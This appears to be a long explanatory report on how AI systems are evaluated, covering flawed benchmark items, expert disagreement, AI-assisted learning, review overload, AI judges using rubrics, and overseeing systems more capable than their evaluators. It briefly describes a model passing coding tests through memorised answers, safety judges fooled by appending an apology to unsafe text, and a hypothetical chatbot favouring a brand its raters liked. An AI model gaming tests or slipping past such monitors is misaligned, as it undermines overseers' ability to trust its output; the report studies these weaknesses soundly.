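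AI companies reported scores on the benchmark for the next year and a half. OpenAI stopped in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It had examined the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. The review found serious faults in about 82 of the problems (59.4%).

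In about 49 of these, the tests were too narrow and rejected working solutions. In one problem, about a tool that draws diagrams of a program's structure, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the original programmer chose and that doesn't appear in the description. A model that solves the problem but gives the function another name fails. In about 26 others, the tests were too wide. One description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a fix for three faults, so a model that fixes only the described fault fails.

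Each of those tests was a reasonable check on the fix it came with. To see why it is a poor check on other people's code, an engineer has to think of other ways a competent programmer might solve the problem. This is probably harder on a first reading of the test than after a strong model has repeatedly failed it, which may be why the reviewers in 2024 missed so many faults. But OpenAI also used at least twice as many reviewers per problem in 2026, so it isn't clear how much the model's failures helped.

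The 82 faulty problems make up 16% of the benchmark, above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%. A model that solved every other problem and failed all of these would score about 84%. The best published score had already reached 80.9%, which left little room for real improvement.

Some models passed faulty tests because their training data contained the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that the project had added this parameter in a later version, so its pass is better evidence of memory than of programming skill.

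In the audit, OpenAI partly excused the failures of models it sells, though it was also criticising a benchmark it had made. A more important limitation is that the audit examined only problems that a model often failed, which works well for finding tests that reject correct code but not for finding tests that accept incorrect code.

Many of the official answers in Humanity's Last Exam were wrong. The exam has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects. According to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 subject experts contributed, competing for $500,000 in prizes. The makers released it in January 2025 and offered rewards for finding errors. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, they removed every error correctly reported by 21 March before finalising the questions.

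In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, reported a check of the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions by its agent Crow and independent experts. About 29% of the official answers conflicted directly with peer-reviewed research. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) adds that research supported about half of the answers and that the remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation. The errors had remained despite the reward scheme and about six months of public use.

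The exam's own reviewers were also experts, but according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. FutureHouse's reviewers compared each answer with published papers, which takes much longer.

The makers kept a question only if leading AI models got it wrong, which would also have raised the share of questions with wrong official answers. Suppose that contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong official answer, and that models correctly answer 80% of the other 950. That leaves 190 sound questions. Nearly all of the 50 bad ones also remain, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. About 21% of the remaining 240 questions then have a wrong official answer, up from 5% of those submitted. OpenAI's audit used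 the same effect, since the problems that a strong model keeps failing include broken ones as well as the hardest.

A conflict with published research doesn't prove that an answer is wrong, because papers contain mistakes too. Scale AI ran its own check after FutureHouse's report and put the error rate at 18%. The benchmark's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, reported in October 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it.

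Other benchmarks probably have similar faults. Epoch AI now reviews benchmarks, and in October 2026 it published verdicts on four more, rating one verified and three flawed. Another four had not released enough information for a verdict.

### Where expertise gives out

Experts can also miss things in material they know very well. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), scientists judged an AI system's answers to questions about their own papers. In the first stage, three scientists with 15 to 40 years of research experience examined 68 answers alongside a developer of language models. One answer described how a team had tested an array of microphones. The developer noted that it lacked detail, while the scientist saw that it left out the main early test, which had taught the team most of what it learned about improving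 the array.

In the second stage, ten other scientists judged answers about their own papers. They readily noticed incorrect or incomplete answers but tended to overlook faulty citations and subtle fabrications until the researchers gave them a list of common errors. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from looking again.

The feedback scientists get could explain this. If they misdescribe a result, a co-author or referee is likely to object, but a wrong citation rarely causes them trouble. Human colleagues also hardly ever invent a source, so scientists have had little reason to check whether each source exists. Language models do invent sources, so a checklist written by someone who knows this can help even the leading expert on a paper.

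Experts may also notice the same thing and disagree about how much it matters. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners for the Thai bar graded the same 15 exam answers. All three had the official grading rules and a reference answer. They agreed closely on ten of the answers. The other five were on a question about when a director without authority can commit a company to a deal. Some candidates reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section, which protects outsiders who dealt with the company in good faith. One examiner gave these answers 1 or 2 out of 10, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8.

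The grading rules award at most 1 point to a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning, and 7 or 8 to one with good reasoning. They don't specify which applies when the decisive section is missing. A strict examiner can argue that the conclusion doesn't follow without that section, so the candidate may have guessed, while a generous one can argue that the candidate knew how the case should be decided and left out one step. The examiners had written the questions and reference answers themselves, so ignorance of the law is unlikely to explain their disagreement. Averaging their marks would give about 5, which none of them thought was right.

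Examiners rarely find out whether a candidate they passed became a careless lawyer, so those who mark too strictly or too leniently don't learn this from their work. They could agree on a common rule before grading, which would make their marks more consistent but wouldn't show that the rule was good.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues point to a similar problem in academic review. In 2014 the AI conference NeurIPS sent 166 papers to two separate committees, and each rejected roughly half of the papers that the other accepted. Their agreement was better than chance, because a committee that accepts a minority of papers at random would reject most of the other's choices.

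Agreement doesn't show that experts are right, either. Companies often compare two versions of a web page by showing each to a random group of visitors and counting how many buy something or sign up. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, asked fifteen experts in this kind of testing to predict which version had won. Their agreement with each other was 0.53, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but their agreement with the actual results was about 0. In an earlier test, more than 200 professionals got an average of 2.3 out of 8 predictions right. Dooskin also describes this as no better than chance, presumably counting "neither version won" as a third possible answer.

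The fifteen experts also agree too much to count as fifteen independent opinions. If the correlation between any two of them is 0.53, a standard formula makes them equivalent to 15/(1 + 14 × 0.53), or about 1.8, independent experts. Even a thousand such experts would be equivalent to fewer than two.

Unlike bar examiners, these experts can see the results of their tests, but they seem to learn little from them about the next page. Dooskin found that knowing what kind of change a company had made, and how often that kind had won before, was almost useless for predicting new results. The environment therefore seems to lack regular cues, which are Kahneman and Klein's first condition for trustworthy intuition.

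Dooskin's company sells AI predictions of these tests' results, so it has an interest in showing that people predict them badly. In its main collection of tests, 44% of the recorded winners did not win by a statistically significant margin. If the experts' tests had the same weakness, some of the predictions marked wrong may have been right. Even so, a company can run the test instead of asking anyone to guess, and an expert who understands the field's limits would recommend doing so.

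### Learning with AI help

People build domain understanding largely by doing the work and correcting their mistakes. If AI systems do the work, fewer people may learn enough to judge it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 software developers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant capable of writing the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

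According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the developers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others. Those with AI finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance, although four of the 26 without AI ran out of time on the second task. Scores differed most on questions about finding errors in code. Developers without AI had made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how.

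Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and identified six ways of using the assistant:

| How the developer used AI | Developers | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
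| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Started with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The twelve developers in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly above the group without AI, while the twelve in the bottom three averaged about 33%. This suggests the harm comes from letting the assistant do the thinking. But the developers chose how to use it, and those who asked for explanations may already have been more curious or more able.

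The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it doesn't show what the developers would remember months later. It didn't test their ability to judge criteria either, though someone who can't find an error in a program will struggle to write a test that catches it. In an earlier trial by Shen and Tamkin with 20 people, the gap in scores was even larger. AI did save time in that trial, partly because people without it got stuck on ordinary Python.

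*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a similar pattern across controlled experiments on learning. AI help can improve people's performance on a task, while their ability to work without it afterwards stays the same or falls. The results vary a great deal with the design of the interaction, and the paper doesn't conclude that AI is eroding learning on a large scale. Because the experiments involve people acquiring a skill, they are weaker evidence about whether an expert with twenty years' experience will lose one.

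### More output than people can review

More immediately, experienced people can't read everything AI systems produce. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least three-quarters of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of output could overwhelm human reviewers long before AI produces work that experts can't understand. Consistent with this, they found that reviewers' comments per line of code had declined, and that the rate was far lower still for code from automated accounts.

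Some people at AI companies describe losing touch with the work. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they realise they have no idea what they have been doing. These accounts may not be typical. But Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, where "led" means that Claude completes most of a task and a person supervises, corrects and approves it. As Bodkin and colleagues point out, this definition doesn't require the person to understand what they approve.

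An expert's approval can be as unreliable as a novice's when the expert lacks time. Suppose 20% of changes to a program contain a flaw, and a reviewer catches 80% of the flawed changes they read and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones. The reviewer has time to read only one change in ten and approves the rest unread. Out of 1,000 changes, the reviewer reads 100, catches 16 of the 20 flawed ones and rejects 4 good ones. That leaves 184 flawed changes among the 980 approved, or about 19%. If the same reviewer had time to read every change, 5% of the approved changes would be flawed.

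A reviewer could do better by choosing which changes to read. A change to how a program stores passwords deserves more attention than one to the colour of a button. To choose well, the reviewer needs a good understanding of which parts of the program depend on each other, and that understanding will become less accurate as more of the program is code that nobody has read.

### AI as a teacher

AI can also help people understand things they would otherwise never have attempted. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 software developers at Microsoft about what AI let them do that they could not do before. About 45% described doing familiar work faster, and 37% described taking on work that had been beyond them. Developers reported learning new skills with AI. They also wrote down standards they had followed but never stated, so that AI systems could use them,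 which is close to writing a rubric.

The survey recorded what developers believed they had learned, and people are poor judges of their own understanding. Choudhuri also found a gap between what AI systems can do and how reliably they can judge their own work, so developers have to judge it. A developer who uses AI in an unfamiliar field may therefore have to check its work before learning enough to check it well.

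Competitive programming offers a less subjective test. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice and contest website that doesn't prevent AI use, from 2018 to 2025. It examined which of them reached two international competitions that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The results were consistent with the competitions selecting people who used AI to support their practice rather than to avoid it. The study was observational, so it can't establish that how people used AI made the difference.

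Two programmers using AI can produce equally good work even if only one of them understands it. A company choosing people to evaluate AI systems therefore can't judge candidates by the quality of their AI-assisted work, and would learn more by watching them look for faults without AI.

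## Whether AI judges can supply the understanding

An AI judge can read every change to a program, which human reviewers don't have time to do. To take over the reviewing, it would need several abilities, and it could have some without the others. It has to apply a good rubric correctly if it is given one, and otherwise write its own, which means working out what matters in the task. To write a good rubric, it has to recognise what kind of problem it faces, usually without a hint. An AI judge could tick the five items on the knee checklist accurately but never think of adding one about other medicines. It might even know how ibuprofen interacts with warfarin and be able to explain it, but not realise that a question about a sore knee calls for that knowledge.

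### Writing rubrics and applying them

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, March 2026) gave the same judges different rubrics to separate writing a rubric from applying one. The benchmark has 1,147 pairs of answers to requests about coding, science, safety and other subjects. People had already picked the better answer in each pair. The researchers took the pairs from existing datasets and kept those likely to mislead a superficial judge. In some, the worse answer was better formatted, more confident or at least 1.5 times as long. In others, the request had many requirements, or an answer reached a plausible conclusion through faulty reasoning.

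Two annotators independently wrote a rubric for each request without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their versions. Most rubrics have four to six yes-or-no items. Some items cover requirements the user left unstated, such as rest breaks and accessible routes on a walking tour for elderly people.

Each judge then chose between the answers with no rubric, with a rubric it had written, and with the human rubric. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each judge agreed with people's choices.

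| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Random guessing would give 50% accuracy. Some judges scored below that because the researchers had chosen pairs in which the worse answer looked better. Judges were 22 to 28 percentage points more accurate with human rubrics than with their own. GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, did better with human rubrics than Gemini 3 Pro did with its own.

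Extra computing power didn't make up for poor rubrics. When GPT-4o-mini generated 32 rubrics per request instead of 4, its accuracy fell slightly, from 48.0% to 46.8%. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with only two items drawn at random from each human rubric.

An AI judge can reach the wrong verdict by relying on its own rubric. In one case, a user wanted Java code to translate every possible query from the database language SQL into the query format of MongoDB, another database system. No short program can realistically do that, so the human-written rubric required the answer to say so and to state which queries it supported. The model assumed in its rubric that complete coverage was possible, and it required particular software libraries that the user hadn't mentioned. Using that rubric, the judge accepted an answer that falsely claimed to handle every query and rejected an honest one.

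In another case, a user asked what the savings on 120,000 would be after 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric rewarded asking for the rate, but the model's rubric rewarded correct arithmetic, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed 3%. The knee checklist has the same fault, because it deducts marks from a chatbot that asks about other medicines and waits for a reply.

The gap was widest on safety. DeepSeek-v3.2 chose correctly on 33.8% of the safety pairs with no rubric, 31.3% with its own and 95.0% with human rubrics. Gemini 3 Flash scored 25.3% with its own rubrics and 91.3% with human ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to models failing to write rubric items that require a refusal. A judge whose rubric rewards only helpfulness will tend to prefer the answer that complies with a harmful request, which would explain why these judges did worse than chance. Only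 about 80 pairs (7%) concern safety, so each of the low figures could be off by roughly ten points, but the gap is more than 60 points.

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, describe a related weakness in the AI judges that companies use to filter harmful content. Adding an apology to an unsafe text can make the judge classify it as harmless. The judge seems to have learned what refusals sound like rather than what makes a text dangerous.

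The results probably overstate the gap on ordinary requests, because the researchers picked pairs that expose superficial judging. Developers have also released much stronger models since. The researchers' measure of rubric quality is harsh because it counts any item that matches nothing in the human rubric as a hallucination, although the item could be a sound requirement that the annotators overlooked. The accuracy figures don't depend on that measure, but they do depend on the human rubrics being good. In the spreadsheet study, RubricCraft's better first drafts likewise came from a generator that had seen the right answer.

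### Errors that remain with a good rubric

Even with human rubrics, no judge did better than about 85%. Only some of the errors that Zhang and colleagues describe were mistakes in applying the criteria. If the rubrics had contained all the understanding the judges needed, all of the errors would have been of this kind.

Some of the AI judges' mistakes are clearly execution errors. One rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge wrote that answer B didn't provide one, then chose B anyway because it explained the problem better. Understanding the domain wouldn't have helped, because the judge had already found the fault. A simple program could prevent this mistake by collecting the judge's verdict on each rubric item and failing any answer that misses an essential item.

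Other errors came from the rubric. A user wanted a screenplay about a real quarterback from the NFL, the American professional football league. One answer was a screenplay about an invented player. The other had a real player but put him in college football, and it wasn't a screenplay. Both failed, so the judge counted the items each had met and chose the screenplay. Zhang and colleagues classify this as poor execution, but the rubric gave no way to decide which failure was worse, and deciding that would require knowing what the user wanted the piece for.

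In a third case, both answers about drinking enough water met every item, and the judge invented another criterion to separate them. More careful marking couldn't have settled this case either. Some pairs may also have no clearly better answer, which would make people's recorded preference partly arbitrary.

The ceiling therefore understates how well judges apply rubrics, though the paper doesn't report how many errors each cause produced. Gemini 3 Flash was wrong on 42% of pairs with its own rubrics and on about 15% with human ones, so the human rubrics removed nearly two-thirds of its errors. On these pairs, its main weakness was deciding what to look for. Skill in applying the rubric also matters, since GPT-4o-mini judged only 73.4% of pairs correctly with the same human rubrics.

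A reference answer helps a judge less than a rubric does, because it shows one good answer without indicating which departures from it are acceptable. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025), three language models took the qualifying exam for the Polish body that hears disputes over public contracts. They did satisfactorily on multiple-choice questions about the law, but none passed the part in which candidates write a judgment. AI judges also graded the exam, and their assessments often differed from the official examining committee's. It takes some legal understanding to tell which departures from a reference judgment matter, since different wording can be harmless while a change to one cited provision can have serious consequences. The models dated from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

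### Recognising the problem

Someone writing a rubric for a professional task first has to see what the task really involves. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026), a benchmark released in April 2026, tests whether models see this unprompted. It has 223 tasks, most drawn from real incidents in areas such as company acquisitions, contract negotiation and clinical pharmacy. In each task, the model gets the raw material a professional would have and has to produce a document, but it isn't told what sort of problem it is dealing with.

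In one task, a manager needs a performance improvement plan for a senior engineer whose behaviour has led three colleagues to quit. According to the file, the engineer once sued a former employer for wrongful termination and is solely responsible for three critical systems with little documentation. An experienced manager would realise that the plan may end up as evidence in court. It should set goals the engineer can meet alone, since otherwise the engineer can blame uncooperative colleagues. It should also require the engineer to document the systems. Every leading model wrote an ordinary coaching plan with collaborative, subjective goals.

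The rubric for each task has 15 yes-or-no criteria, five of them mandatory. A response that misses any mandatory criterion scores zero. Meeting all five earns 40%, and the other ten criteria determine the rest of the score. Most tasks have at least one mandatory criterion that checks whether the response avoids a specific mistake that experts predicted.

In each model's best run out of three, Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the 16 models, meeting all the mandatory criteria on 27.9% of tasks. The eight leading models averaged 17.8%. On the tasks where Opus scored zero, it still met about 60% of the criteria for thoroughness, such as using the data well. A grader who only added up the marks would have seen a lot of competent work, much of it on the wrong problem.

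The scoring rule accounts for some of the low scores. A model that met each of five independent criteria 77% of the time would meet all five only 27% of the time. Whether the rule is too strict depends on the work. One badly chosen goal could give the engineer a winning argument, but missing one point in a market analysis might matter less. No human professionals took the test, so nobody knows how many of them would pass. All 16 models failed the same 107 tasks. Some of these may be very difficult, but others may have an unfair criterion, as OpenAI found when it examined the programming problems that its model kept failing.

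Maloo reports that the models can explain the relevant concepts when asked directly, and concludes that they have the knowledge but fail to apply it. That is plausible, but Maloo did not run the same tasks with a hint about the type of problem. If a hint raised the scores a lot, the main obstacle would be recognising the type of problem; otherwise, the models would also be failing at the analysis itself.

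KWBench tests how well models do the work and doesn't test them as judges. A judge has the advantage of seeing finished answers, and a good one might alert it to the lawsuit. But a judge that took the task for ordinary coaching would probably write a rubric that rewards collaborative goals, and then mark down the plan an experienced manager would choose. The judge in the database request made the same kind of mistake when it saw an honest answer and rejected it.

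### Grading answers to problems the judge cannot solve

KWBench's grader, Gemini 3 Flash, met the mandatory criteria on only 13.5% of the tasks when it attempted them itself, but grading a task didn't require the ability to solve it. The grader checked one response against one criterion at a time, such as whether the engineer could meet every goal in the plan without relying on others. This didn't depend on understanding why the criterion mattered, because an expert had already worked that out. Maloo didn't compare the grader's verdicts with people's, so their accuracy is unknown.

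The case is different when the judge has to find the error without criteria. Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, started from the intuition that judging an answer requires solving the problem. They gave AI judges pairs of answers to exam questions, one right and one wrong. On the easier questions, the best judge picked the right answer 83% of the time in English. On 99 hard science questions, the best judge was right 65% of the time. Several reward models picked the wrong answer to the hard questions more than 80% of the time.

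Those were 2024 models, and current ones are far better at science. The experiment also showed only that harder questions are harder to judge. Son and colleagues did not check which questions each judge could answer itself.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) makes a more direct comparison. The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash plant errors in a strong model's answers to 500 hard requests, mostly about software and mathematics. One kind of error removes a crucial detail. For example, a database command that should delete inactive accounts loses its condition and deletes every account. A small model, Qwen3-8B, then tried to repair each answer, once with feedback explaining what to fix and once without. In 574 cases it succeeded only with the feedback, so the researchers knew which of the two resulting answers was better.

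Gemini 3 Flash tried to repair the same flawed answers and then judged the small model's pairs of answers. It chose the better answer 87.7% of the time when it had managed the repair without feedback, and 72.2% of the time when it had needed the feedback.

This correlation doesn't establish a limit on what the judge can grade. It was right 72.2% of the time on errors it couldn't fix unaided, so it can evidently grade many things it can't solve. The 15.5-point gap may also have a common cause, since subtle errors are hard both to fix and to notice. The researchers sorted the cases afterwards by how the judge had performed, and they tested only one judge this way. A stronger test would teach the judge what it needs to solve a randomly chosen set of cases, then check whether its judging improves more on those than on the rest.

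Other results in the same study suggest that the judges' difficulty is partly one of attention. When a flawed answer differed from the original only in the planted error, the judge preferred the original at least 96.6% of the time. It did much worse when the answers also differed in other ways. In 205 cases, Gemini 3 Flash had fixed the error only when given feedback. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model from the same family, preferred the fixed answer in only 54.6% of these cases, and Gemini 3 Flash in 54.4%. Answers revised without feedback contained more style changes, which the judges seemed to favour over the correction.

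A stronger judge helped when the model being evaluated was much weaker. Qwen3-8B chose correctly between its own revisions 67.6% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly between Qwen's revisions about 81% of the time. An AI judge also decided whether each error had been fixed. On planted errors, it agreed well with human annotators (0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance). On complaints from real users, agreement was only 0.24, so the lower accuracy that Don-Yehiya and colleagues report in that setting deserves less weight.

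Son and colleagues also found that comparing answers helps a model notice errors, even when its knowledge of the subject hasn't changed. They put false information into 54 answers to questions about Korean culture and other topics. GPT-4o spotted 9 of the errors when it saw only the altered answer, and 26 when it also saw the original. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's count rose from 9 to 32.

Some researchers infer that a model that can translate can probably also tell good translations from bad, while others reply that comparing translations is easier than producing them. Chehbouni and colleagues hold that how well a model performs a task may still affect how validly it judges that task, because a judge that lacks the skill may miss part of what makes the work good. The evidence fits this weaker claim. If a judge can't solve a problem, that is a reason to trust its judgments of solutions less, especially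 if nobody has told it what to look for.

### Giving judges expertise

If AI judges are worse at deciding what to look for than at checking for it, an obvious remedy is to give them more expertise. Researchers have tried drawing out expertise the model already has, writing it down for each task, and tuning a judge until it agrees with experts. A judge that had gained understanding would also do better on tasks the experts had never considered.

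*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) gives the example of an investment pitch that a language model wrote for a company selling school tutoring in China. AI judges gave it more than 9 out of 10 and praised its formatting and revenue projections, but none mentioned that China had banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects in 2021. The researchers then had each judge write down relevant knowledge about the subject, list the biases it might be prone to, and create a rubric for the task before scoring.

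Claude 4.5 Opus lowered its score from 9.3 to 6.5, citing the ban and contradictions in the financial figures. GPT-5.1 gave the pitch 3.7. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept its score at 9.9 and praised the company for turning policy constraints into an advantage. These judges already had the relevant knowledge, and the procedure led some of them to use it. It can't supply knowledge that a model lacks, and Gemini's score shows that a model can recall a fact without recognising its importance.

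The study also has no human ratings, so it can't show that the new scores were more accurate. With the procedure, judges agreed more about educational and academic writing and less about literature. Song and colleagues take this as a sign of deeper judgement, since professional standards are more settled in education than in fiction. But each judge wrote its own rubric, and different rubrics would reduce agreement even if none contained new knowledge.

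Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) had experts write down the knowledge for *DEER*, a benchmark of 50 tasks across 13 subjects in which AI systems write research reports. Its general rubric has 101 items that apply to every report. For each task, an expert also listed what an adequate report should contain, as statements a judge could check against the text, and a second expert reviewed the list. The researchers then compared the scores of five AI judges with those of human experts on 45 reports.

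| What the AI judges received | Average correlation with experts |
|---|---|
| A request for an overall score | 0.63 |
| A list of general dimensions of quality | 0.66 |
| The 101 rubric items as well | 0.64 |
| The experts' notes on the task as well | 0.73 |

Two human experts' scores correlated at 0.81. The long rubric didn't help by itself, probably because items that fit every report don't specify what a particular physics report must explain. The experts' notes did help the judges, but that understanding came from the experts. Notes on one report are of little use for a report on another subject, so each new task needs another expert.

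The judges would also repeat the experts' mistakes. The experts based the tasks on questions from Humanity's Last Exam and consulted its official answers and explanations. Many of those answers turned out to be wrong, at least in chemistry and biology. The second expert may have caught some of the errors, but a judge that relies on the notes would penalise a report for correcting any that remained.

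In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe a third approach, which their company, Forum AI, uses to evaluate how AI systems report the news. Senior experts explain in interviews why they approve or disapprove of particular outputs, and staff turn these reasons into written standards. Other experts label examples by those standards. Engineers then adjust an AI judge until its labels match the experts' as closely as possible.

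The judge sorts each source cited in a news answer into one of six types, such as scholarly or commercial, and flags state-controlled outlets. It matched the experts' consensus well on about 150 citations that the engineers had not used for tuning. On a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, it scored 0.81 out of 1 for type and 0.97 for state control.

Forum AI also had two AI coding agents build judges without expert help. The expert-tuned judge's agreement with experts about which sources were bad was 0.79, where 0 is chance, compared with 0.03 and 0.30 for the agents' judges. Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that a capable model alone can't close the gap, but the comparison was uneven. The agents got a minimal task description, no expert labels and one round of revision. They had to guess what Forum AI's experts meant by a bad source, a category that included outlets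 writing outside their main area of competence. A human expert might have guessed badly too. Even the expert-tuned judge's scores for whole answers correlated only 0.37 with the experts'.

This judge's standards also come from experts, but it can apply them to citations that no expert has seen, which DEER's notes don't allow. Once the experts have settled the standards, the engineers change only the judge. If a new kind of source fitted none of the six types, such as a website that uses AI to rewrite other outlets' stories, the judge would still have to assign it to one of them until people noticed the problem and revised the list.

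Borrowed expertise may be all a company needs for a stable task with good standards, but it's much less useful for discovering that the standards are wrong. The experts who predicted the results of web page tests agreed fairly well with each other, but their predictions hardly matched the results. An AI judge tuned to their consensus could match it closely and still be unable to predict which page would sell more.

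### What agreement between judges is worth

Developers usually defend an AI judge by showing that its scores correlate with people's. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that this is weak evidence that the scores measure what they are supposed to, because researchers have often collected the human ratings inconsistently. In their example, SummEval, a widely used set of rated summaries, human raters compared several summaries at a time and scored fluency from 1 to 5. Later studies had AI judges score fluency from 1 to 3 or from 1 to 100, sometimes with a different definition or none. A judge's scores could correlate with the human scores under all these conditions without anyone knowing what the two sets of scores had in common.

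Agreement between AI judges is even weaker evidence, because it can show that a checklist is clear without showing that it is complete. Three judges could correctly give the reply about the sore knee full marks on the checklist, and so approve advice that could cause a serious bleed.

Song and colleagues measured how much of AI judges' agreement comes from sharing a rubric by having three judges from different companies score the same writing. When each judge wrote its own rubric, their scores correlated at only 0.22 to 0.25 on average. When the judges wrote their own criteria under the same five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity), the correlation rose to between 0.54 and 0.70. The researchers estimate that shared structure accounts for about 62% of total agreement. The headings contain no subject knowledge, so that part of the agreement can't come from shared expertise.

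Judges can also share blind spots, kinds of flaw that all of them miss. Suppose each of three judges catches 80% of flaws. If they miss flaws independently, all three miss only 0.8% of them (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), so about 2 out of 200 flawed outputs would get past all three. Now suppose that none of the judges can detect 15% of the flaws, and that they miss the others independently. Each judge still catches 80% overall, but about 30 of the 200 flawed outputs get past all three. The judges' individual catch rates are the same in both cases, so those rates alone don't determine how reliable a unanimous approval is.

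KWBench suggests that models tend to fail the same tasks. The eight models that together solved the most tasks all failed the same 110 of the 223, compared with about 46 if their failures had been independent. Some of that overlap may come from very hard tasks or unfair criteria. But on 19 tasks that no tested model solved, the predicted mistake was to take a helpful, cooperative approach to situations where someone had a motive to mislead. Maloo suggests that training on human preferences may encourage this tendency. Since most developers train their models in similar ways, using judges from several companies may not remove it.

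However, the models overlapped only partly in the tasks they passed. The best model passed 61 tasks, and the eight together passed 113. Several models might therefore suggest more of the missing criteria than one would, if someone can tell the good suggestions from the bad. A simple vote doesn't do that, because a majority can outvote the one model that understood the task. When Son and colleagues combined the verdicts of several large models in 2024, accuracy improved only slightly and stayed below that of GPT-4o alone, apparently because the models tended to make similar judgements.

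Averaging can make AI judges appear to agree more than they do. Song and colleagues' three judges ranked 32 language models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but their scores for individual pieces of writing correlated at only 0.72. Each model's average covers 100 tasks, so random differences between judges largely cancel out, but a shared bias, such as one towards polished formatting, remains. A company could therefore reasonably use such judges to tell a weak model from a strong one, but still be wrong to train a model on their scores for single answers.

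Disagreement between judges is often more useful than agreement, because it shows people where to look. An investor would have had a reason to look up the Chinese law when one judge gave the tutoring pitch 3.7 and another gave it 9.9, but no such warning when the judges agreed that it deserved more than 9.

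## Judging a system more capable than the evaluator

When two AI judges disagreed about the tutoring pitch, an investor could settle the matter by looking up Chinese law. This is not possible when the system being judged is better at the work than any available person or AI judge. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes the human judge as fast becoming the weak link, because AI systems produce longer, more complex and more strategically optimised outputs, and because training builds people's errors of judgement into the next system.

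Researchers have proposed several ways to give a weaker evaluator some of the understanding it lacks. Most of them help the evaluator apply criteria already chosen. It is less clear that they can reveal missing criteria.

### What the gap consists of

A more capable system may use facts that the evaluator doesn't know. A chatbot advising on the sore knee might account for a drug interaction that only one recent journal article describes. This gap is fairly easy to close, since the chatbot or anyone else can point the evaluator to the article.

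The system may also reason further than the evaluator from the same facts. Suppose the man takes five medicines and the evaluator has read the leaflet for each, but only the chatbot has worked out what all five together will do to his kidneys. Since reading another leaflet won't help, the evaluator has to follow the chatbot's reasoning or find some other way to check its conclusion.

Finally, the system may have information about why it chose this output. Perhaps the chatbot recommended one of two equally good painkillers because its raters tended to prefer replies that named that brand. An evaluator who knew everything about both drugs could still miss this, because the reason isn't in the reply. The system might not be able to describe the reason, but its internal workings would contain some trace of it.

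This last gap doesn't depend on the system being more capable than the evaluator. A head teacher may know far more history than a pupil and still be unable to tell whether the pupil copied an essay.

### A string that only looks random

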